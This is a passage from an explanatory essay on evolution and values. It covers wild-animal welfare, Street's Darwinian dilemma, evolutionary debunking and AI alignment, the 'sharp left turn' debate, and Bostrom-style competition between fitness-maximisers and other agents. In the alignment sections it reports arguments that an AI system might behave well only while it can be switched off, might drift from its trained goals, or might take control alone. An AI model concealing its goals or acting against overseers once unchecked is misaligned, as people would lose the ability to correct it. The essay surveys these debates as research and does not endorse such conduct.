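An animal that can't feel pleasure or pain has a welfare of zero, however it dies. If only one in a hundred of the 10,000 bullfrogs lived long enough to feel anything, 100 would count towards total welfare. Two of these would survive, and if the other 98 each starved for a day, their suffering would add up to 98 days instead of 27 years.

Darwin published a book on emotions in people and animals in 1872, but scientists paid very little attention to animal emotions in the heyday of behaviourism, a school of psychology that studied behaviour and avoided talk of inner experience. *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (Veit, 2025) describes how interest has grown over recent decades.

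Ng's test for feeling was flexible behaviour. If feelings evolved to guide choices, an animal whose responses are all fixed would gain nothing from having them. The test is hard to apply because a conscious creature can also do things automatically. A goose that sees an egg outside her nest rolls it back with her bill, and she finishes the movement even if someone takes the egg away. Some biologists concluded that this was a mindless program. Ng answered that when he learned to drive, he sometimes reached out to push in the choke just after seeing that it was already in. One rigid habit therefore doesn't show that geese feel nothing.

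Many biologists accept that birds and mammals behave flexibly, but there is more dispute about other vertebrates and invertebrates. The largest broods in the table, and so the highest rates of early death, belong to lobsters and frogs, whose capacity to feel is less certain than that of starlings and dogs. An animal's capacity to feel also depends on its age. An egg that a fish eats on its first day has no working brain, and by Ng's reasoning a larva that drifts without making choices would have little use for pain.

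### Are most moments bad?

Ng found it difficult to imagine that an animal which dies before mating could have a good life. This seems right for a tadpole that hatches and starves, if tadpoles feel hunger. It is much less obvious for a young starling that leaves the nest, feeds with the flock all summer and is killed by a hawk in October. The starling never breeds, so it counts as a failure in Ng's argument, but the bad part of its life may have lasted a few minutes.

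Ng's own theory also implies that feelings take too many of the body's resources to have all the time, and he thought this was why people feel neutral for most of the day. If other animals are similar, most moments in nature are neither good nor bad, and the balance depends on a small number of intense ones. An animal dies only once and may eat or play every day, which is a reason to think the balance is good, but it may also suffer from hunger, cold and parasites every day.

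Better observation could help decide between them, but animal welfare science has concentrated on negative experiences at the expense of positive ones, according to a 2019 review quoted by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Researchers know more about how to recognise when an animal is in pain than when it is enjoying itself.

The 2019 correction changed some opinions. Wild Animal Initiative's *Correcting a model on the balance of suffering in nature* (2019) reported that the balance "could go either way". But the disagreement has continued. Later posts that link to *How much do wild animals suffer?*, Groff's account of the error for a general audience, include "Most Animals Have Bad Lives" (August 2025) and "Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments" (February 2026). The second title is sensible advice for both sides, because these arguments can give either answer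 and are little help until someone measures the costs.

For now, calculations of how many young die early are a better reason for pessimism than any theory about the resources feelings use. They strongly suggest that selection produces far more early deaths than anyone would choose, but they don't show that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature as a whole, because that depends on which of the young can feel and what the survivors' lives are like.

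### Valuing nature for other reasons

Many people who love wild places have never asked whether the animals in them are happy. Groff and Ng observe that most theories in environmental ethics treat natural processes as valuable, either in themselves or as useful, and that few locate that value in individual animals. Someone can want a marsh to exist, for example, because it is beautiful, its species live nowhere else, or nobody designed it.

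Mill thought that hurricanes, mountains and the night sky inspire awe because they are vast and powerful, and that people easily mistake this awe for admiration of something good. His point applies to anyone who concludes from the grandeur of nature that its animals must have good lives. It has less force against someone who values the grandeur itself and makes no claim about the animals.

The two kinds of value can lead to opposite policies. Groff and Ng mention that some authors think the suffering of wild animals could justify destroying their habitats, which would horrify most conservationists. Since the balance of welfare is unknown, Groff and Ng recommend studying it further while supporting conventional views on conservation, because conservation's effects on people are better understood.

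## If selection made human values, why do they not aim at fitness?

In past environments, animals that ate when hungry, mated when aroused and protected their young left more descendants than animals that did these things less. None of them had to want descendants. People have therefore inherited hunger, lust, love of children and curiosity, and hardly anyone strongly wants fitness itself.

### Motives that worked in the past

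An animal that wanted only descendants would struggle to decide whether to eat a berry, because it would have to work out years in advance how the berry might affect its health, its chances of mating and the survival of its young. A taste for sweetness leads to nearly the same choices immediately. An animal also could not have aimed at fitness before it could understand what fitness was, and humans have had the theory of natural selection only since 1858.

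Biologists used to model animals as if they were trying to maximise their number of offspring. This was often a useful shortcut for predicting how animals would forage or choose mates, but few biologists thought it described what went on in an animal's head. Since the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have instead described minds as collections of adaptations, each responding to something that used to correlate with fitness, such as ripe fruit or a healthy mate.

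If the environment changes, a motive can remain after its link with fitness has weakened. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, but they still want sex as much. Bostrom notes that someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate sperm or eggs as often as they could. A man with twenty children by donation leaves ten times as many copies of his genes as a man who raises two. Yet few men are eager to donate sperm, because few people care much about "reproductive success abstractly conceived".

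Bostrom also points out that couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any extra children alive. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human motives fit earlier conditions better than present ones. Those motives might catch up if conditions stopped changing.

People still care about having children. Many who would never think of donating sperm spend twenty years bringing up two children. They love those particular children, and few of them think about how many copies of their genes exist.

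Some motives specify behaviour much more loosely than others. Curiosity may have led a forager to find out which plants were edible, and it now leads people to build telescopes and study abstract mathematics. Selection favoured curiosity without fixing what people would be curious about, so they can take up astronomy even though selection could not have favoured it for its own sake.

### Selection shaped the judges too

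People value much of what these motives lead to, including health, friendship and the survival of children. But selection also shaped the minds they judge with, which weakens their approval as evidence that selection tends towards the good.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) lists judgements that people make in almost every culture. For example, people think they have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers, and that being treated well is a reason to reciprocate. She then reverses each judgement. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would walk off cliffs, and one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young. Such creatures would leave few descendants, which helps explain why we don't find people with these values.

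Street thinks selection acted on tendencies simpler than moral beliefs. A bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks, for example, and chimpanzees seem to feel that another chimpanzee's grooming calls for help in return. She does not think people inherit moral beliefs directly, because differences in belief come mostly from culture and upbringing. But humans already had many of these simpler tendencies when they acquired language and began to reflect, and their moral judgements grew partly out of them. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel called on to kill another man's infants, and the mothers might not resent it for long. Street expects that their considered morality would then have been different too.

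If selection made human values, people would approve of much that it produced whether or not it tracked anything valuable. The overlap between what selection favoured and what people value is therefore weak evidence that selection tracks value. Similarly, if a child raised entirely on one cook's food grows up to praise it, the praise is weak evidence that the food is good, because the child would probably have liked whatever the cook served.

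This also helps explain why the overlap is only partial. Selection acts separately in each lineage, so it favoured tapeworms that lived well in intestines and people who found worms disgusting. Culture and reflection have changed human judgements further, so an official may love his nephew and still think it wrong to give him a job.

### Street's dilemma

Whether an evolutionary origin should make people less confident in their moral beliefs depends partly on what moral truth is. Street challenges realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, even the attitudes people would have after reflection. She argues that a realist must say how selection relates to these independent truths, and that neither of the two possible answers works.

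A realist could say that selection's influence on people's values has no relation to the truth about what is valuable. Street compares this with setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, and people's values would match the truth only by luck too.

A realist might reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But people can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, together with ordinary facts. If selection distorted the whole set of values people started with, reflection will make their values more consistent without bringing them closer to the truth. Street likens this kind of reflection to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

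The other answer is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was valuable. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured humans who responded to reasons, much as it favoured giraffes with long necks. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. The judgement that one should return favours was useful because it led people to return them, just as a reflex is useful because it pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The judgement would have had this effect whether it was true or false, so its truth adds nothing to the explanation.

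Street thinks that many ordinary value judgements are true, such as that parents are right to care for their children, and that realism can't account for this. She defends constructivism instead, the view that moral truths depend on the attitudes people would hold after suitable reflection. On this view, the match between human values and moral truth is no coincidence, because selection helped to form the attitudes that moral truth depends on.

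Even on this view, a trait does not become good by spreading. Selection influences what is valuable only through people's attitudes, so people could still reflect on a trait that selection favours and reject it.

### Replies from realists

Realists can try to explain why our values match moral truths without claiming that selection favoured an ability to detect those truths. Suppose that suffering is bad whatever anyone believes about it. Because pain steers animals away from injury, selection produced creatures that dislike it and, eventually, people who judge suffering to be bad. If so, their judgement is correct, and not by luck. David Enoch has offered a similar explanation, which assumes that survival is good.

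Knut Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true, and the other side if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced about how anyone knows moral truths.

Such replies use a value judgement to show that value judgements are reliable. A philosopher descended from Street's imaginary lion-like people could start from the premise that killing a rival's infants is good, and explain just as neatly why selection had led his people to the truth. Realists can answer that people cannot check any of their faculties without relying on some of them. But people with bad eyesight bump into things, and nothing comparable happens to people with bad values. These replies therefore show that a realist's beliefs can fit together, but give little reason to become a realist.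 They are most convincing about pain, since it is hard to believe that agony seems bad only because of how humans happened to evolve.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends tracking theories, which Street considers unscientific. He argues that the three main objections to them fail and that moral attitudes could have tracked moral facts.

Others think her argument proves too much, an objection set out in a Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011). Selection also shaped people's judgements about what they have reason to believe, so if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief. Many philosophers find it absurd that what counts as good evidence might depend on people's attitudes. A defender of Street could answer, as Ruse does about trains,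 that selection favours true beliefs about physical dangers. But that doesn't settle whether a person *ought* to follow the evidence, which is another question about value.

A realist who won this argument could still have little support for the track-record claim. If Artiga is right, selection may have made humans good judges of value, but that would not mean selection favours valuable traits in tapeworms, or even in humans.

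### Choosing values for AI systems

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on appropriate values. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to beliefs that selection gave us.

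If an engineer found good reason to think that evolution had debunked all her values, it would be odd for her to build them into a powerful machine. Telling the machine to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction is also a value judgement. Dale and Saad think arguments against all values are the least plausible kind of debunking argument. Narrower ones target particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species. If the argument against species preference succeeds, an AI system that simply follows human preferences could treat animals, or conscious machines, worse than it should.

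A developer can't avoid the problem by leaving values to a vote or a survey, because someone has to decide whose preferences count, and debunking arguments may affect that decision. People may also want an AI system to consider the best evidence, including evidence about where their values came from. Constructivism doesn't fully protect human values either, because people might give up a value on reflection once they learned its origin.

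A capable AI system might also find or invent debunking arguments and change its values in response. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could hide the arguments, since the premises are scattered through large datasets and a system might notice that something was missing. Training a system to accept good debunking arguments has risks too. A system that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal feeling might go on to reject loyalty to friends and family for the same reason. It might even look for arguments that would replace its values with ones easier to satisfy.

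They recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little. A safe system could become dangerous if it responded badly to a debunking argument, and responding correctly would not fix a system that was already dangerous. If a system keeps a mistaken value, people can correct it later, as long as the system lets them. This advice is sensible if the system's initial values are tolerable, though people wronged because of those values would have to wait for a correction.

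Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which may act only when most or all of its members agree. As a test, they suggest giving three copies of the language model GPT-4 different moral views and showing them made-up evidence that the human belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a fictional person in return for a slightly larger budget. If the decision had to be unanimous, one vote against would stop the killing.

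This gives more protection if the members make different mistakes. If a bad argument has a 10% chance of persuading each of three members, and the chances are independent, it persuades all three once in a thousand times. If any argument that persuades one member also persuades the others, that rises to one time in ten. Copies of a single model may be closer to the second case, even with different instructions. Dale and Saad also suggest varying the members' design and training data, and they say the idea needs experiments.

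### How far have people departed from fitness?

Developers who know what values they want an AI system to have still need to get it to adopt them. They usually train a system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its behaviour scores better on some measure. Some researchers see human evolution as a warning about this method. In their view, selection favoured fitness but produced humans who want other things, so training an AI system to promote human welfare might also produce a system that wants other things.

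Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, says that people plainly trade fitness off against many other things. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanical process that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. Most people would refuse, even if guaranteed to remain just as attractive to mates. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children swapped their bodies, including their genes, for silicon ones.

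These examples support Soares's modest claim that people do not aim at fitness. He also claims, more controversially, that the future would go badly if AI systems cared about goodness only the way people care about fitness. Two goals can lead to the same behaviour in ordinary conditions but to very different behaviour once someone has the power to pursue either to an extreme. Once people knew how, they made contraceptives so that they could have sex without pregnancy. A powerful AI system might find similar ways to achieve whatever goals it had acquired without benefiting anyone.

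The best reply is that people have kept much of what selection favoured, including love for their children. AI systems might also keep some kindness, especially if they have to work with others who need to understand and trust them. Soares thinks this reply is wishful and rests on a misunderstanding of where human kindness came from. The theory of reciprocity partly supports his doubts, since an agent that no longer needs anyone's help has nothing to gain from being trusted.

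Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, was struck by how well humans have done at natural selection's supposed goals. She admits that if people cared only about spreading their genes, families with fifty children would be common today. But she understands natural selection broadly, as favouring whatever comes into existence and stays there. Humans might one day spread to other galaxies, which very few things could do, and they would do it with urges that evolved for life 200,000 years ago. She recognises that humanity may destroy itself first. If she is right, motives produced by a crude process can keep serving its supposed goal in conditions very unlike those in which they arose, which is an encouraging precedent for AI training.

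However, selection in the usual sense does not favour a population for lasting, as the foxes illustrate. Survival is also useful for almost any purpose, so agents with all sorts of motives will try to survive. Far fewer motives would lead an AI system to look after people, so human success at staying alive is weak evidence that it would.

Jacob Cannell defends a version of Grace's view that considers only genes. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that humans are a success for evolution because the species has done extremely well by any reasonable count of gene copies. He thinks it doesn't matter whether individual people want to spread their genes. He expects many AI systems, each at least slightly concerned for humanity, whose other aims will largely cancel out.

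This would be little comfort if one system took control, because the outcome would then depend on its values. Cannell accepts that the comparison with a whole species fails in that case. He imagines a single medieval person taking over the world by magic and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that human genes would still do well, which is much lower than a developer would want.

### Was fitness ever the target?

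Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, thinks that much of this debate starts from a mistake. He imagines breeding 100 moths for pale colour, where a single gene has a pale version and a dark one:

| Versions carried | Moths | Chosen to breed |
|---|---|---|
| Two pale | 36 | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 |

The moths start with 120 copies of the pale version and 80 of the dark one. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation has 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The pale version has a fitness of 5,400/120, or 45, and the dark version has a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly, so it would be strange to say he was selecting for fitness.

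Sotala argues that the same is true in nature. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives this reading some support. It examines four definitions of fitness and finds that each can serve as a measure of the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

The traits that selection favours also change, and sometimes selection reverses. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote that protects them from it. They spread by killing their rivals, but once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy and selection favours bacteria that stop. Once the toxin has disappeared, making the antidote wastes energy too, and after most bacteria have lost it, making the toxin is an advantage again.

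On this view, selection favoured several separate desires, including the desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and people still have all of these. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children.

He also denies that contraception was the first thing to separate sex from raising children. Anthropologists recorded that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden for many years, have tended to want smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Modern couples may be weighing similar things and, like foragers, choosing smaller families.

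But this evidence may not support Sotala's argument. A forager who can carry only one small child might raise more children in total by not keeping every newborn, just as a bird can raise more chicks from a smaller clutch. If so, forager parents increased their fitness by limiting their families. A couple who could easily feed six children don't increase theirs by stopping at one, even if the same feelings guide them.

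Sotala tentatively draws a hopeful conclusion about AI. Selection kept changing which traits it favoured, but it favoured caring about offspring fairly steadily, and humans still do. A developer can train an AI system for the same thing throughout, such as caring about human welfare, so the system might keep what it was trained to value even more reliably. He regards this as weak evidence and is wary of arguing from evolution at all.

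A critic replied to Sotala that the traits selection favours are not arbitrary. A breeder can choose pale moths by tossing a coin, but in a wood pale moths spread only if paleness helps them survive and reproduce, so it is reasonable to say that selection was for survival and reproduction all along. The critic agreed that people have kept their old desires, but thought this was the problem, because a desire can stay the same while its results change completely. An AI system might please people only because they could switch it off. Once they no longer could, it could behave very differently while still wanting the same things.

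Sotala accepts that a system may stop behaving as its developers intended when conditions change, but he rejects the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect this to be catastrophic. The critic gave the eradication of smallpox as an example of old motives producing something entirely new. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood it, and that those who had lost family to the disease might have cheered. If AI systems changed only that much, people would generally be happy.

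Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution and AI training are too different to compare. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a point at which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. In most species, a generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, and what it learned is lost when it dies. Selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits in the next generation. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, their abilities grew far faster than selection could adjust their motives. AI training has no such delay, because it repeatedly adjusts the same system that does the learning.

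This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to repeat human history. It is weaker for a system that keeps learning after training, or that passes what it learns to later copies, because its abilities could then grow without further training of its motives.

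## Do agents lose by caring about more than their own spread?

People want friendship, music and understanding as well as children, and this hasn't stopped them from spreading over most of the planet. But their rivals so far have been other species, and other people who wanted much the same things. Bostrom worries about a different kind of rival, the fitness-maximiser, which spends everything it has on its own survival and spread. He contrasts it with eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake. (The word comes from the Greek for flourishing.)

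A eudaemonic agent could fall behind because its values forbid some profitable strategy, or because it leaves resources unused or spends them on things that bring no return.

### Fewer options

Suppose a trader can earn 8 by selling quietly, 9 by advertising or 12 by lying about the goods. A trader whose values forbid lying earns 9, and an unscrupulous one earns 12. The same reasoning applies to any list of strategies:

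best result from the permitted strategies ≤ best result from all strategies

If everyone else behaves the same either way, an agent with more options can always do at least as well as one with fewer, because removing options may remove the best one but can't add a better one. A constraint puts the agent at no disadvantage if the strategy it forbids was a bad one anyway, as when a baker refuses to poison customers.

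The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, gives the example of good agents that will not lie, cheat or steal competing with an agent that will. He adds that the most competitive strategy might involve exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent would see as a drawback but its rival would not. He cautions people who take comfort from the success of liberal societies that it provides about a hundred years of evidence on a very large range of possible political strategies.

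The inequality also assumes that each agent finds its best strategy. A trader who overestimates his chances of getting away with a lie may end up poorer than one who never considers lying.

### When being bound pays

In practice, other people respond to how an agent behaves. Suppose a customer can hand £10 to an agent who will turn it into £30. An honest agent splits the £30 equally with the customer and so earns £15, while a cheat keeps it all. Cheats earn twice as much as honest agents if customers always hand over the money, but nothing if customers can always tell the two apart. If customers recognise a cheat with probability q, the cheat earns £30 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than the honest agent's £15 when q is above one half.

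Repeated dealings have a similar effect. If each honest deal leads to another with probability p, an honest agent earns an average total of £15 / (1 − p), whereas a cheat earns £30 once and loses the customer. Honesty earns more when p is above one half. But an agent without scruples can deal honestly for years and cheat when it expects no further business, so it does at least as well as an agent that can't cheat. An honest character is worth more than honest behaviour only if customers can see it and prefer to deal with agents that have it.

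Bostrom imagines a future war over resources among minds that can scan one another and control their own motives, which lets them commit permanently to an alliance and prove it. Rival coalitions would bargain for the support of agents that had not yet joined one. Some eudaemonic agents might strike a good deal with the eventual winner, and they would then be permanently safe because nobody could change allegiance. Bostrom thinks this would be a wasteful and risky way to reach security.

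Binding themselves in this way helps eudaemonic agents survive, but it gives them no lasting advantage, because a fitness-maximiser could do the same if that helped it spread. As with reputation, partners have little reason to reward kindness to those who have nothing to offer.

### Wanting less

Suppose two communities each farm 100 acres in a region of 1,000. One wants no more land, and the other ploughs all the unclaimed land it can. Eventually the first still has 100 acres and the second has 900. The first community's share of the farmed land has fallen from a half to a tenth, although nobody has taken any of its land. Much the same happens to a community that wants more land but refuses to drain marshes, if its neighbour drains them.

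In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson grants that people may be content to pursue their values with the resources they can get. But he says they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining share of future behaviour.

This is right about shares, provided that rivals can use what contented agents don't take. It is less clear whether contented agents should mind having a smaller share, since they have what they wanted. They would have a practical reason to mind if a neighbour with nine times as much land could also raise nine times as many soldiers.

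An agent can care about more than its own spread and still want a lot of resources. One that hopes to fill a galaxy with happy people has as much use for the galaxy as one that hopes to fill it with copies of itself. The argument from resource scope therefore applies to modest or picky agents, while an ambitious one might escape it by imitating its rivals until it has the resources it needs.

### Nine per cent against ten

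An agent that wants plenty of resources will still accumulate them more slowly if it spends some on enjoyment. Suppose every agent earns 10% on its resources each period. Fitness-maximisers reinvest all their income. Eudaemonic agents spend a tenth of theirs on things like music and parties, so their resources grow by 9%. The eudaemonic agents start with 99% of all resources, and the fitness-maximisers start with 1%.

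After n periods, the fitness-maximisers' resources divided by those of the eudaemonic agents will be:

(1/99) × (1.10/1.09)<sup>n</sup>

The two groups are equal when (1.10/1.09)<sup>n</sup> = 99. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.09), or about 503.

| Periods | Eudaemonic agents' share | Their resources, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.5% | 5,500 times |
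| 250 | 91% | 2.3 billion times |
| 503 | 50% | 6.7 billion billion times |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 2.7 × 10<sup>37</sup> times |

If a period is a year, the two groups draw level after about 500 years. For the first hundred years, the eudaemonic agents would hardly notice the change. They also get richer in every period, even as their share collapses.

### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". In the first, eudaemonic agents gradually lose their resources to fitness-maximisers and die out, as usually happens when one type of organism outcompetes another. In the second, which is the only one the growth example shows, they survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling.

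But growth like that can't last. A group that began with one hectare would need the surface of about 130 million Earths by the time its share fell to a half. Once resources stop growing, a group loses resources as its share falls.

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, illustrated this with a hypothetical savings bank that pays one of its two depositors 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million from them in proportion to their savings. This leaves each depositor's share of the total unchanged, but the difference in interest steadily increases the share of the one earning 2.01%. If the two start with equal savings, the one earning 2% holds 1% of the total after roughly 47,000 years and eventually has nothing. The limit on savings represents limited food and shelter, and the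 interest rates represent how efficiently two species produce offspring.

Hardin's principle is that "complete competitors cannot coexist", and it applies only when both populations live in the same place and in exactly the same way. He admitted that the principle can't be tested on its own, because when two similar species coexist, ecologists assume that their ways of life differ somehow. He also described experiments in which Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but not always the same one, even when Park kept conditions as constant as he could.

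Differences in how agents live could also protect eudaemonic agents. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, points out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest. A limited energy budget forces each species to specialise, and when one species becomes very common, selection favours variants of other species that can counter it. Intense competition can therefore produce variety, but the example is less reassuring about advanced agents, since almost any of them could use the same energy and raw materials.

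Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property from much more powerful neighbours in the long run. Even if they could, he thinks the result would be a disaster, because fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something better. Strict property rights would protect only what eudaemonic agents already owned, and fitness-maximisers would usually reach new territory first because they grow faster.

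Someone who wants as much happiness as possible in the universe should agree with Bostrom, but someone who mainly wants good communities to continue somewhere could be satisfied with a tiny share of very large total resources. Bostrom allows that agents without feelings could be beneficial if they increased the total by enough. If property-owning robots took 90% of all resources but made the total twenty times larger, everyone else would have twice as much as before.

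### How slack protects what does not pay

Slack is what an agent has left after meeting the demands of survival and competition. Suppose a household needs 100 units a year to live on and spends another 20 on music. It can afford this on an income of 150. If incomes fall to 110, a household that keeps spending 20 on music will be 10 units short, while one that spends nothing on music will get by. A love of music can therefore last for many generations while incomes are high, then disappear within a few generations after they fall.

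If unmusical households used their extra 20 units to raise more children, love of music would become rarer even with incomes of 150, as in the growth example. Slack therefore fully protects a value only if those who save resources don't use them to make more copies of themselves. Rich countries are somewhat like this today, because people with money to spare usually don't spend it on having as many children as they can.

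Millidge sees less value in slack. He argues that when selection relaxes, traits drift, and most random changes make an organism worse without producing anything that people value. In his view, kindness and love came from competition, because groups whose members cooperated defeated those whose members did not. One reader of his talk replied that neither slack nor competition systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, saying that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but doesn't always.

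Slack can protect valued traits that already exist, even if it doesn't create them. Many people with free time use it deliberately for things they care about rather than just drifting.

### Why fast copying could use it up

Average income rises only if the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for the past two centuries. Bostrom attributes this faster growth partly to an evolutionary disequilibrium in which people want fewer children than they could support. Biology also limits population growth, because a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes around fifteen years to mature.

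Neither limit is permanent. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of contraception, and culture could change faster than genes. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a Christian community that rejects birth control. A 1953 study found that Hutterite women had nine children on average. If every child stayed in the community and families remained this large, 1,000 people would have about 1.8 million descendants in the fifth generation. That assumption is doubtful, since children can leave and customs can change.

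Technology could remove the biological limit. Bostrom discusses uploading, a hypothetical process in which a machine scans a brain in fine detail and a computer runs a working model of it. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. The same is true of AI systems. A population of either could double within days.

Suppose uploads start with incomes 100 times what they need to keep running, and their number doubles every week. If the economy didn't grow, the average income would fall to subsistence in less than seven weeks. Even if the economy doubled every four weeks, this would take less than nine. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Settling other planets wouldn't help for long either, because even settlers travelling at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than an exponentially growing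 population would need them.

Copies need computers to run on, so a shortage of hardware would eventually stop the growth. But by then the average copy would earn only enough to cover its running costs, and one that spent a tenth of its income on music couldn't cover them. This is the return to subsistence that Bostrom fears. It would happen only if nobody restricted copying and at least some uploads wanted to copy themselves that much. He thinks it is safe to assume that some would.

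### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom gives two examples of what competition might do to such a population. In one, uploads find that they can buy abilities instead of keeping them:

1. Researchers learn to separate parts of a mind, such as those for arithmetic or language, and to connect them to parts of other minds.
2. Parts that follow a common standard work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages everyone to standardise.
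3. Uploads stop doing their own arithmetic because they can buy it more cheaply. They then buy language, and finally hire specialised modules to make their personal decisions.
4. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves become like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time they lose out.

The economy that remains might contain structures far cleverer than any human, but nobody who has experiences. Bostrom says it would be, in a sense, "an uninhabited society". He compares the structures to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for conscious individuals.

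Human-like minds might survive if the parts of a mind work well only when they have developed together. For example, an arithmetic module might need to suit a particular language module, and both might need to suit the part that makes decisions. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to count on it, because the design of human minds may suit only the limits of human brains.

Carlsmith also raises the possibility that any mind able to model itself and the world is conscious. If so, competition could not remove consciousness from agents without making them less capable. This would help less in the outsourcing scenario, where perhaps no single module needs a model of itself.

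### All work and no fun

In the other scenario everyone stays conscious, but selection favours those who only work. Humour, friendship, sport and philosophy were once adaptive, or came from motives that were, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will remain so. The fittest future worker might spend all its time on repetitive tasks that improve some measure of output only at the eighth decimal place.

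Such a worker wouldn't have to be miserable, since selection could favour one that loves extreme precision just as readily as one that fears falling behind. A world of these workers would be better if they were happy, but it would still have no jokes or friendships.

Carlsmith compares this to a demanding job that gives employees just enough holiday to keep them productive. By this reasoning, play would survive to the extent that workers did worse work without it. Nobody knows how much play a mind that doesn't tire would need to work well.

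### Would showing off save the arts?

People and animals do many things with no obvious practical use. The usual evolutionary explanation for some of these is that they are signals that are hard to fake. A peacock must be healthy to carry a huge tail, so peahens that prefer such tails get healthier mates. Perhaps future agents would also need to dance or write poetry to show their abilities.

Bostrom can't rule this out but gives several reasons for doubt. Many displays exist to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mates. Better evidence might also replace displays. A bank deciding on a loan looks at the applicant's accounts and takes little notice of an expensive watch. Similarly, an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most displays unnecessary. If a poem used 20 units of resources and an inspection used 1, agents that chose inspection would have 19 more units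 left for growth.

Displays can also be worthless. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth. Gang violence may also be a display. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether future displays would be ones we value.

His strongest point is about inspection, because it applies even to beautiful displays. It depends on agents letting others inspect them, though refusing would look suspicious.

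### Alexander's Moloch

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularised a wider version of this worry in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". In the passage quoted by *Notes From Moloch*, agents competing for one thing discover that they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Once some do, the rest must do the same or be replaced. Everyone ends up no more competitive relative to the others than before, but without the thing they gave up.

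Science is one of his examples. Stricter statistics would make published findings more reliable, but a researcher who adopts them alone will have fewer striking results to publish. Researchers might all prefer that everyone use the stricter methods, and still not switch.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that niceness could triumph if they were only 95% selfish. This is plausible for the scientists, since a little public spirit may be enough to make them praise careful colleagues and distrust careless ones. It is less convincing over many generations. If the unselfish 5% slows an agent's growth by even one percentage point, its share keeps shrinking, as in the growth example.

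Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay does not separate two problems clearly enough. In an arms race, both countries would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so both would gain from an enforceable agreement. An honest firm with a dishonest rival has a harder problem, because the rival profits from dishonesty and has no reason to give it up. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help agents coordinate to avoid losses they all suffer, but he doesn't think coordination will help against a rival whose values give it an advantage.

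### Hanson's prediction

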